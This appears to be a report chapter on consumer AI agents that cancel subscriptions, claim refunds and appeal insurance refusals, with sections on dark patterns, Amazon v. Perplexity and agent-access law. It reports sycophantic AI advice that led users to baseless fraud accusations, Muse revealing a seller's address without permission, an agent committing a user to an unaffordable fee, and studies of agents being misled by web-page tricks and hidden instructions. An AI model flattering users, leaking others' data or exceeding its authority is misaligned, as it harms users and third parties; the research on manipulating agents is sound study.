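Meta launched its AI agent Muse in September 2026. Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, where it can use a browser, fill in forms, send emails and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate agent on the same machine has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can do other tasks without asking if Meta considers them "low-risk", according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Meta expects most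 people to stay on the free version. The paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, work similarly. The user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do on its own (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The user still approves every purchase. At first, individuals needed a plan costing at least $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026).

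Rowan, a more specialized agent from the budgeting app Rocket Money, texts customers when it spots a way to save money and can find and cancel forgotten subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026).

Meta told reporters that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent in its first month and a half. According to NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), Meta says shopping is the most common use, so probably far fewer people have used Muse to fight a company's paperwork.

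A $20-a-month agent is poor value for someone who only wants to cancel one forgotten subscription. An inattentive subscriber typically wastes about $68 on a $15 service, which would pay for little more than three months of the agent, and the customer could forget to cancel the agent too.

### Cancelling a forgotten subscription

Suppose a woman pays $15 a month for a video service she stopped watching six months ago. She wants to cancel and get back the $90 she has paid since then.

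**Finding the charge.** Her agent needs access to her card statements or her inbox. ChatGPT users in the US can connect their financial accounts, and free users have been included since October. Software can easily spot the same amount leaving an account every month, so agents are probably most reliable at this step. It may also be the most valuable step, because an agent that asks "Do you still watch this?" directly counters the inattention that subscription companies profit from. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) calls the result "one-word cancellations".

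An agent can find only what its user lets it see. Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston whom NPR interviewed, gave Muse access to his email but won't connect his bank account. With only an inbox to search, an agent would miss any service that charges a card without emailing a receipt. Payment records also don't show whether someone still wants a service. A backup service that a user still wants but never opens looks like a forgotten one, and if the agent cancels it, the user could lose the only copy of their photos.

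**Reading the terms.** Next, the agent has to find out how the service accepts cancellations and whether it refunds unused months. Language models are good at finding a clause in a long contract, but they are less dependable when an important document is missing. Couch-Friedman (2026), a consumer advocate who writes for the travel site The Points Guy, describes a customer whom the car rental company Sixt had charged $2,300 for damage. The customer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the photos she had downloaded. Claude pointed out that they all had the same timestamp, suggested that Sixt might have falsified its evidence, and advised her to accuse the company of fraud. But the photos were all from the start of the rental, and she had not downloaded the ones from the end. She had not sent the letter accusing Sixt.

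**Signing in.** A Dot can use logins saved in the password manager 1Password or in ChatGPT's own. The user approves once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). This is convenient if cancelling takes several visits. But if a web page contains hidden instructions meant to misdirect agents, an agent that obeys them may already be signed in to the customer's account. OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it. Some sites also try to keep agents out. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that The RealReal, which sells secondhand luxury goods, is making it harder for agents to log in. If the video service texts a code to the woman's phone, she may have to give it to the agent herself.

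**Clicking through.** Muse and Dots both have browsers, so six clicks like those on Amazon's old cancellation pages would take their users almost no time. The agent could also check that the account shows a closing date, which would protect people who would otherwise close the window too soon. Special offers are harder to handle, because the agent has to interrupt the user or guess whether she would accept, for example, three months at half price. Meta lists form-filling among Muse's abilities but gives no success rate, and pages that steer people away from cancelling are harder than ordinary forms.

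**Phoning.** Some companies make customers call. Lindsey had Muse phone to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price on another, which saved him about $500 a year. One enthusiast's experience shows that an agent can do this, but it is little evidence of how often agents succeed. A call centre that insists on speaking to the account holder would still stop an agent.

**Asking for the refund.** Muse noticed that some shirts Lindsey had bought were now cheaper and suggested that he ask for a price match. The shop refused. Muse then suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, and he got $54.11 back. He told NPR that he "never would have thought of it". Muse only advised him, and he contacted the shop himself. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of a Dot that notices a recently bought TV is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and, once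 the user approves, starts a refund request itself.

Megan Roszak, a business founder with twins, used an agent called Fo to return things she had bought online. She told CBS News for *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that she used to give up on such returns because they were annoying, but this time she got $250 back. She was already entitled to refunds for goods she returned, and Fo made them easier to get.

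**Keeping proof.** Muse shows its user a record of everything it has done and plans to do, but a company can still deny receiving the request. The woman also needs proof from the company, such as a confirmation email or a reference number, and the agent should save it before leaving the page.

**Following up.** Someone has to check next month that the $15 charge has stopped, which people easily forget. Muse and Dots keep working between conversations and can look at the next statement. An agent with access to the messages of Apple's credit card customers could also have helped them by pointing out that Apple wanted a second form.

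### Measured benefits

These users were pleased enough to tell a reporter their stories, so a randomised shopping experiment provides stronger evidence. Researchers gave 1,608 people $15 each to buy real gift cards in an online marketplace. They varied how much of the price people saw at the start and how much was added later as mandatory fees, a practice called drip pricing. Some people had an automated assistant that pointed out when the same card was available for less and linked to the cheaper offer.

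Drip pricing raised the average price people paid for the same card by up to about 10% compared with showing the full price at the start. The assistant reduced cases of overpayment by 63%. It also made showing the full price the most profitable choice for sellers, who otherwise earned the most by hiding fees.

That last result matters most for friction in general, because the assistant let customers make the comparison that an honest company needs them to make. If the result holds outside the experiment, tools like this could lead some sellers to drop hidden fees without a new law. But the assistant had an easy task, because the cards were identical and the cheaper one was always the better buy. Subscription services and insurers differ in many ways, and a tool that compared how hard they are to leave would need data they don't publish. Sellers might also keep hiding fees if only a small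 minority of their customers had such a tool.

Advice from a general-purpose chatbot may have the opposite effect. In an experiment reported by ProMarket, people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. The results may differ because the gift card assistant only had to find a lower price, whereas a chatbot asked what to buy can lead someone to a more expensive choice. Cancelling a named subscription is more like finding a lower price, because the user can easily check whether the agent has done it.

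The food stamp trial in Pennsylvania is a good model for testing agents on benefit claims. Researchers could offer an agent to randomly chosen people who probably qualify and count how many enrol. An agent should at least do better than the state's phone line did. Researchers would also need to check the forms for mistakes, since an agent that raised enrolment by understating people's incomes could leave them with debts.

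### Bad letters and wrong actions

Couch-Friedman says that people who ask her for help increasingly bring complaints written by AI. Some cite laws that don't exist, and nearly all end with inflated demands for compensation, accusations of fraud and a deadline. Companies often ignore these complaints. She mainly hears from people whose complaints have failed, so her cases show how such letters go wrong but not how often they work.

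One woman bought a $25,000 ring on a cruise and regretted it as soon as she got home. She described the purchase to Claude, which told her she was a victim of "predatory sales practices". On its advice, she disputed the card charge, reported the jeweller for fraud and wrote to the cruise line's legal department. She never asked the jeweller to take the ring back, which it would have done for a full refund within 30 days or store credit within 60. She lost the dispute, and by the time she contacted Couch-Friedman both deadlines had passed. A local appraiser valued the ring at about half of what she paid.

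In the rule for when a claim is worth pursuing, an agent is supposed to help by reducing *c*, the cost of trying. Here it also reduced *p*, the chance of success, from near certainty to almost nothing. A legal threat used to take effort or a lawyer's fee, so people had a reason to start with a polite email. Now that an agent can write either in seconds, its choice between them matters more than how well it writes. Couch-Friedman advises people to ask the AI for the weaknesses in their case, because it tends to agree with their description of the problem.

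Some companies have promised more than their software could deliver. DoNotPay, which began by helping people contest parking tickets, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service. The FTC's order, made final in February 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The case was about advertising, so it didn't establish how often DoNotPay's documents failed.

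Mistakes can be more serious when the agent acts on its own. CBS News reported that one man's agent got him a place at an exclusive annual gathering for a $30,000 fee he couldn't afford. The agent ran on Tasklet, a tool for automating business tasks, whose founder, Andrew Lee, said that this can happen when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. He also said that he doesn't yet recommend agents for shopping. Kinchlow (2026) reports in *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* that Muse gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer the seller's address, and the buyer turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home. The seller told NPR that he had not given permission.

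Requiring approval for every step would prevent some of these mistakes, but only if people read what they approve. Meta's executives worry that too many requests will lead people to approve them by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and lets users limit a permission to one task, service or period. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps can include options to always ask or to let ChatGPT read without asking, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. For the forgotten subscription, a sensible setting would let the agent read statements without asking but have it ask before it cancels anything. The woman would give up some privacy by letting it read, but a wrong cancellation could leave her without the service.

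The user often bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Wells Fargo's terms make customers who give an agent their login details solely responsible for whatever it does. Purchases have more protection. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment system for agents, keeps a card's existing protections for eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Link, the payment service that Muse uses, covers lost or damaged items and some returns. Neither scheme would help the woman with the ring, whose loss came from bad advice, or the seller whose address Muse gave away.

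### What is left to the person

An agent can't go somewhere for its user. Bill Curry, the farmer who drove ten hours to get one injection under Medicare's pilot, would still have had to go in for the injection. A good agent might have found out before he left home that he needed approval, saving him the first trip. It might also have asked whether he could fill in the clinic's last form online. If the clinic had said no, he would have had to drive there or give up.

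Identity checks are a harder limit because they often exist to make sure that nobody else is acting for the person. An agent can use a saved password, but a benefits office that compares a face with a passport needs to see the face. If an agent could pass that check, a thief's agent might pass it too. Organisations could instead let people formally authorise an agent, as they already do with relatives and lawyers, and ask for proof once rather than on every call.

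Reducing paperwork doesn't reduce grief or fear by the same amount. A man closing his late mother's accounts could have an agent contact ten companies so that he doesn't have to explain her death to each one. That would be a relief, but he would still have to find the death certificate and read the replies. An agent might also help someone who is mainly afraid of talking to an official, but not someone who is ashamed to be seen paying with food stamps.

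The last task is deciding what to ask for. The woman with the video service may be glad to keep it at half price, but the agent can only guess from what it knows of her. A wrong guess about a $15 subscription is a nuisance. But a patient whose insurer has stopped paying for her nursing home has to decide whether to stay and risk the bill while she appeals. An agent can set out the costs and the deadline, but the choice depends on how much risk she is willing to take and how she feels about going home.

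## How sellers block or mislead users' agents

If agents start claiming refunds and cancelling subscriptions where people would have given up, some companies will lose money and may try to stop the agents. A company can mislead an agent on its web pages, detect and block it, move the task to a phone line or an in-person counter, or forbid agents in its terms of service and sue over violations. Some of these measures also protect customers from thieves and careless agents, so a company can often give a respectable reason for them.

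### Misleading the agent on the page

Web pages that trick people can also trick AI agents, so a company may not have to do anything new to mislead agents. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (*DECEPTICON*, 2025) tested this on 700 web tasks, 600 on pages they generated and 100 on saved copies of real ones. In a typical task, the agent had to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page where premium shipping was already ticked. In every task, it was possible to avoid the trick and still finish.

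Researchers ran six agents, on models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each task. Depending on the model, the agents fell for 60–79% of the traps on the generated pages and 55–71% on the real ones. The rates for 200 people who did the same kinds of task were 31% and 33%. When the researchers removed the traps from the generated pages, the agents completed almost every task, so the traps caused the failures. Obstruction, the dark pattern closest to a difficult cancellation process, worked on the agents 86–100% of the time and on people 44% of the time.

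More capable models weren't safer. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-VL model fell for 39% of the traps and the largest for 74%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised its rate from 38% to 71%, while OpenAI's o3 stayed about the same. In one task, Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to secure "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another air fryer. With more room, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion might signal a worthwhile product, and bought Air Fryer B.

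Weak agents may also look safe because they fail before they reach a dark pattern. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested six agents on four websites built for the study. Most tests used GPT-4o, with further tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With one dark pattern present, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Skyvern and BrowserUse, two of the best at completing tasks, fell for it about 70% of the time, and Agent-E 12%. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which weaker agents avoided the dark pattern but failed the task. In most, the agent had got stuck or given up early. This probably also explains part of the rise in susceptibility with model size in DECEPTICON, since the smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of the tasks.

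*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in how well AI agents and people avoid dark patterns, which are design tricks that manipulate users. The researchers used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites, including Amazon's. They didn't tell the 29 human participants, 25 of whom later said they had thought the tricks were the websites' own. People avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the five agents, which ran on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, avoided 62–68%. The participants were young and all shopped online at least weekly, so an agent might do better than a less experienced shopper. Both groups nearly always ignored false claims of popularity and usually missed fees hidden behind a link.

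People fell for about a third of the tricks in both DECEPTICON and SusBench, but agents did much worse in DECEPTICON. The experiments tested some of the same models, so the difference probably comes from the tricks. Claims of popularity worked on agents 60–94% of the time in DECEPTICON but only about 7% of the time in SusBench. SusBench's example used such a claim to promote a free trial the user hadn't asked for, which an agent can easily decline. An agent choosing the best product has some reason to treat popularity as evidence of quality. Agents may therefore be better at refusing extras than at resisting pressure on a choice the user left to them.

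### Steering without lying

A shop can also steer an agent with accurate information. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 52 shopping tasks in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task had about 70 products, exactly one of which was best by the user's stated criteria. The marketplaces came in two versions with the same products and prices, but only one version used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, fees revealed late and notices that stock was running low.

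Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the plain version and 17.3% of the time in the version that used techniques to block or mislead them. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, even with little reasoning, but its success rate still fell from 91% to 54%. Li and colleagues then switched on one technique at a time in a simulated general store, where Sol had chosen correctly every time. Sponsored listings alone cut its success rate to 63%, while obstruction alone lowered it by at most 10 percentage points.

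Newer models did better in CAVEAT. With little reasoning, GPT-5 and older OpenAI models hardly ever bought the best product in the general store when the techniques were on, while GPT-5.5 did so 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. Sol's rate rose to 90% when it reasoned for longer. These results conflict with DECEPTICON's less than they seem to, because GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model in DECEPTICON and the gains in CAVEAT began with later models.

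Even so, the best configuration failed when the catalogue was larger. In a store with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, Sol with extended reasoning found the best product 90% of the time without the techniques, but in none of 50 attempts with them. In those 50 attempts, it stopped on the first page of results and bought something that met the user's basic requirements but wasn't the best. The experiment doesn't show that users would have done better alone, because it had no human comparison and few people would read 88 pages.

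Li and colleagues improved the agents by changing the software around them. The software had the agent write down the user's criteria before it started and gave it a tool to check, before buying anything, whether it had searched enough. In the large store, this raised Sol's success rate from 0% to 80% over 15 attempts, while written advice to do the same things raised it only to 13%. In the smaller store, however, the checking made a weaker GPT-5.6 model take 2.6 times as long.

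Most of these tasks were purchases. Cancelling an account favours the agent more, because it can check for a closing date to see whether it succeeded. When a shop buries the best of 2,000 products, the agent may never know that it missed something. Since obstruction alone had little effect on Sol's performance, a current agent could probably get through pages like Amazon's old cancellation process. It is more likely to make a mistake along the way, such as accepting a half-price offer its user doesn't want.

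### Detecting agents and shutting them out

Companies have several ways to tell software from people. A browser sends each site a short label, the user-agent string, which can identify an agent only if its maker cooperates. A site can also check where traffic comes from, which works better against an agent on a cloud server than against one in the customer's own browser. Or it can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software.

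Guo and colleagues had to leave out websites whose CAPTCHAs their agents couldn't get past, so their comparison of people and agents covers only sites the agents could access. They tested agents from 2025, and image-based puzzles should get easier for software as models improve.

Sellers can also detect agents by their speed. CAVEAT's marketplaces copied the request limits that many real shops use. An agent that sent 12 requests in 10 seconds, or 80 in five minutes, had to pass a robot check. If each page of results counts as one request, an agent reading all 88 pages would need more than five minutes to avoid the check. The limit therefore discourages the thorough searching that protects an agent from being steered to a sponsored product. A person who quickly opens a dozen products in separate tabs could also trigger the check.

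Tighter detection can block more additional people than agents, because most visitors are people. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents. A check that catches 90% of agents and wrongly stops 1% of people will block 18,000 agents and 9,800 people. If the site tightens the check to catch 99% of agents, but it then wrongly stops 5% of people, it will block 1,800 more agents and 39,200 more people, or about 22 people for each extra agent.

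Sites that try to stop agents are likely to stop some disabled people too. Many agents read a page through its accessibility tree, a simplified description that browsers produce for tools such as screen readers. A site that made this description worse to confuse agents would also confuse blind customers. Ersoy and colleagues tested such changes, including replacing the text on a pop-up's buttons with pictures of the text, and found that the three strongest agents completed fewer tasks. A screen reader can't read a picture of text either, unless the site supplies a description.

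A shop loses a sale when it blocks an agent that is trying to buy something, but a company that blocks an agent from cancelling keeps collecting payments, including from any people it blocks by mistake. A company worried about security would have reason to check agents at least as strictly at checkout, where they spend a customer's money, as on the cancellation page, so security doesn't explain checks that appear only on the cancellation page.

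### Moving the task to a phone line or counter

A company can avoid web agents by taking a task off the web. Requiring a phone call instead is a weak barrier now that agents such as Muse can make calls. If customers use these agents, the company has to pay staff to answer calls that people would once have abandoned, unless software answers them.

To stop agents from getting customers past a barrier, a company has to require something only the customer can do, such as speaking to staff herself, signing a paper form or visiting a branch. One such step can take so long that her claim is no longer worth pursuing, however much time her agent saves elsewhere. It also burdens customers without agents, who could previously finish the task online.

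Some of these steps are justified. A bank that asks a customer to visit before it moves her savings to a new account is protecting her from theft. Requiring a visit to cancel a $15 monthly service would be harder to justify, since a thief gains nothing by cancelling it. Some places have rules that limit how difficult companies can make cancellation, and a simulation has estimated how phone-only cancellation affects customers with and without agents.

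### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the case, describes how it works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user's browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
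3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The browser on the user's own computer carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's shop. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Both laws apply to people who access a computer without permission. The CFAA carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue.

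Amazon's most specific objection is to disguised traffic. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked. A shop that can't tell agents from people can't investigate faulty agents or block only the dangerous ones.

There is also a security argument for blocking agents. An agent signed in to an account can see addresses and past orders, and hidden instructions on a web page might misdirect it. Responsibility for wrong orders is another concern, because a customer whose agent buys the wrong size will probably ask Amazon for a refund, not the agent's maker. Amazon could address much of this without a ban by requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting what they can do.

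Perplexity argues that a customer who is allowed to shop on Amazon may choose a helper to do it. It also argued that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon does have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because it sells sponsored listings that would be worth less if agents learned to ignore them. But this doesn't make its security concerns false, and a customer's right to choose a helper doesn't explain why the helper should be able to hide.

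In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to stop using the assistant on Amazon while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. The customers had consented, but JOLT Digest explains that the judge treated their consent as separate from Amazon's and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, put the order on hold before it took effect.

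On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the customer was the one who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the order "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Civil liberties groups had supported Perplexity, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which welcomed the result.

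The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, on the evidence so far. They wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Ropes & Gray warn that an agent whose own servers contact a website directly might get a different result. That matters for Muse, which runs on a computer in Meta's cloud and not in the customer's own browser.

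The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. This route has worked before. The data company hiQ won an appeal over whether copying public LinkedIn profiles broke the CFAA, but a trial court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users for breach of contract instead. A large shop would be unlikely to sue thousands of its own customers, but it could close their accounts, and that threat might be enough to stop them using agents. Goldman thinks that letting websites ban agents by contract may leave people breaking rules they have never read, but that otherwise a site owner's clearly stated refusal would have no legal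 force.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Later that month Amazon returned to the trial court and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence about Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The appeal depended on which computers communicated with Amazon's, so new evidence about Perplexity's servers could reopen it. Until a court rules otherwise, Comet can keep shopping on Amazon.

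Amazon also blocked Muse from its shop in September. The August ruling doesn't prevent this. The judges decided that Perplexity probably hadn't broken the anti-hacking laws, but they didn't require shops to let agents in.

### A right to use an agent

Legislation could give customers a firmer right to use agents. Rory Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* (2026) discusses third-party helpers, which consumer law has left out, and laws that would require companies to give access to data. Consumer law mostly sets out what sellers owe customers, such as honest prices or a way to cancel, on the assumption that customers will read the prices and do the cancelling themselves. For most of its history, paying someone else to do this would have cost more than the typical refund. Agents cheap enough to handle a $30 claim weaken that assumption.

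A law could require companies to give a customer's chosen agent the same account information the customer can see, in a form that software can read reliably. The agent could then identify itself, as Amazon wanted Perplexity's agent to do, because it would no longer have to pass for a person. Dark patterns would also matter less, since fees revealed late and sponsored listings misled CAVEAT's agents because the agents were reading a shop's pages. If an agent received every product's full price as data, it could sort 2,112 products at once instead of searching 88 pages.

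Access to information wouldn't be enough for an agent to cancel a subscription. The agent could find the $15 video service and see when it renews, but it would still have to click through the company's pages to end it. To spare it those steps, the law would also have to make the company accept an instruction from the agent. This is a bigger demand, because an agent can do more harm by sending a wrong instruction than by misreading information.

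Privacy is the most obvious objection. Years of purchase records can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, and the customer would be giving them to the agent's maker, which may have its own uses for them. Other people's details may also be exposed, as happened when Muse gave a buyer a seller's home address. A rule limiting each agent to the data its task requires would reduce the risk. An agent looking for forgotten subscriptions needs the names, amounts and dates of recurring payments, but not a list of everything the customer has bought.

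If companies must obey agents, a thief who obtains one customer's authorisation could use it to commit fraud at many companies at once. A company could confirm each new agent with the customer through its own app, and ask again before sending money anywhere new. But if companies design these checks themselves, the checks could become another obstruction. A regulator could set one standard check and allow stricter ones only for transactions where a mistake would be expensive, such as bank transfers.

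Companies would also have to pay to build and maintain the connection. If it cost $200,000 a year, that would be 10 cents per customer for a service with two million customers and $100 per customer for a shop with 2,000. The cost is a good reason to exempt small firms, but a weak reason to exempt large subscription services, which already show customers the data on their account pages. A reluctant company could still supply data that left out fees or was often unavailable. Regulators could catch some of this by comparing what agents receive with what customers see on the website.

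## Health insurance, where both sides have automated

Bryan Kopsick has Crohn's disease, a painful inflammation of the bowel, and has taken the drug Remicade every eight weeks since he was 12. His insurance changed in January 2026, and his new insurer, UnitedHealthcare, wanted him to try cheaper drugs, according to Bloomberg's *Mark Cuban-Backed Startup Uses AI to Fight Denied Health Claims* (2026). The insurer, the doctor and the patient can all use AI in a dispute like this. US health insurers and hospitals have been using automation against each other for several years.

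### From request to outside review

A request for an expensive drug can go through four stages:

1. The doctor's office sends the insurer a form, medical records and usually a letter explaining why the patient needs the drug. Its AI tools draft the letter, fill in the form and check for missing documents.
2. The insurer decides. Its tools sort requests by difficulty, compare them with the coverage rules and summarise the records for human reviewers.
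3. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal to the company, usually within 180 days. Doctors' tools pick out the refusals that an appeal could reverse and draft the appeal. A patient can have AI check the refusal against her policy and write an appeal of her own.
4. If the insurer refuses again, the patient can often ask an independent reviewer to decide. AI can help her here too. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of reusing a state regulator's wording from an earlier case in which it overruled an insurer.

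Insurers initially refuse about one in ten requests, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI). In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal 12% of refusals and win 82% of those appeals, so about nine in ten refusals stand.

Few refused claims reach an outside reviewer. KFF counted at least 5,881 cases that did in HealthCare.gov plans in 2024, about one for every 14,500 claims that insurers refused. Reviewers in California, New York, Oregon and Washington reversed 46% of the refusals they saw between 2019 and 2023, and the insurers had to pay, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*.

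### What AI-written requests leave out

AI can already make a good medical argument. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write letters for 45 invented cases in five medical specialties. The letters were scored for accuracy, their account of earlier treatments and whether they answered the insurer's likely objection. The prompt left out that objection, so the AI had to know or guess the insurer's rules. All three models averaged over 97%. GPT-4o was weakest when the insurer required the patient to try cheaper treatments first, as in Kopsick's case. It fully addressed that requirement in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 15 for Claude and 14 for Gemini.

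The letters were much worse on administrative details. Many insurers need billing codes to process a request, but none of GPT-4o's letters included them, and only about half of the others did. Only 12 of the 135 letters specified how long the approval should last. A doctor's record system usually holds the codes, so connecting the AI to that system would probably help more than improving its prose.

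The study measured the quality of the letters, not whether insurers approved them. Its scores may also be inflated, because Awan and Raza corrected 62 automated scores by hand, all upwards, and didn't systematically look for scores that were too high. Their invented cases came with complete histories, while real records often have gaps that an AI might fill in incorrectly.

### The gains and the "supercharged flaws"

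Mello and colleagues, who reported how many insurers use AI, also discussed 21 tools sold by vendors in a January 2026 Health Affairs article. Most of the tools serve either insurers or doctors and hospitals. Only two were "collaborative", meaning that both sides work from the same information, according to Xsolis' *Stanford Analysis Validates Collaborative AI Approach to Utilization Management*. Xsolis sells one of the two, so it has a reason to publicize that count.

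Mello and colleagues expect AI to speed up approvals, make appeals easier and help doctors' staff send complete requests. They also fear that it will "supercharge" the flaws of a process that already refuses too much. Many laws and company policies rely on a human reviewer to catch bad refusals, but a reviewer who is short of time or medical training may accept whatever the software recommends. Tools that predict when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on whether anyone can look after her at home. Fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI, so a doctor contesting a refusal may not know whether AI was involved.

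Mello and colleagues assessed tools at Stanford's own hospitals and found that some staff preparing insurance requests knew very little about how generative AI goes wrong. Doctors' offices can therefore make the same mistake as insurers.

It is unknown how far these fears have come true. According to Becker's, in *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, Mello and colleagues found no study that compares refusals, or wrongful refusals, with and without AI. Insurers also haven't published how long staff spend on the files they refuse, which would show whether people really check the refusals. The average time across all files wouldn't show this, because it could be short simply because software approves the easy cases at once.

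### Appeal services for patients

Claimable, founded by Warris Bokhari, a doctor who used to work for a large insurer, charges patients about $50 to write and send an appeal. By April 2026 about 4,000 people had used it, and about three in four had their refusals reversed, according to Bean's *A third player enters the AI arms race*. Bokhari put the success rate at 80% in TIME (2026) and 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*.

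Counterforce Health, a North Carolina non-profit, drafts appeals for free using the refusal letter, the patient's policy and medical research. *AI Declares War on Denials with Neal Shah*, published by CareYaya, another company of Counterforce's co-founder, gives Counterforce's success rate as over 70%, compared with 40–50% nationally. It also describes Maxwell, a voice agent designed to phone insurers. Holden Karau, who created another tool for writing appeals, Fight Health Insurance, told KFF Health News in *Fight Health Insurance — With Help From AI* that the goal was to make health insurance "suck a little bit less".

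The success rates come from the companies themselves, and they don't show how much the AI helped. People who seek out an appeal service and pay for it probably have stronger cases than most, and they have more at stake. Claimable says it has recovered more than $30 million, which works out at roughly $10,000 per successful patient. It also covers only a limited list of conditions, which may favour treatments with good evidence behind them.

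The success rate of appeals also depends on the type of insurance, at about 34% in marketplace plans and 82% in Medicare Advantage. If 85% of a service's users had Medicare Advantage and the rest had marketplace plans, it would win about 75% of its cases even if its letters were no better than average. Claimable's users may have a very different mix of plans, but we can't tell from a single success rate. A fair test would offer the service to a random half of the people who ask for it and count how many in each half get their treatment.

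Even an average letter could help a lot if the patient would otherwise have sent nothing. At a 34% chance of success, and ignoring the patient's time, it is worth paying $50 for an appeal when the refused claim is above about $150. GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step* offers a set of appeal documents for $5, which lowers that threshold to about $15. Both thresholds would be higher for people with weaker cases than those who appeal now.

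Claimable sometimes sends letters to executives, politicians and journalists as well as to the insurer. In one case, the insurer gave way within a day after Claimable contacted the patient's senator and governor, the insurer's chief executive and the investor Mark Cuban. This method would not work for everyone, because a senator's office might act on one such letter a week but would have to ignore most of them if every patient's software sent one.

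### A model of the contest

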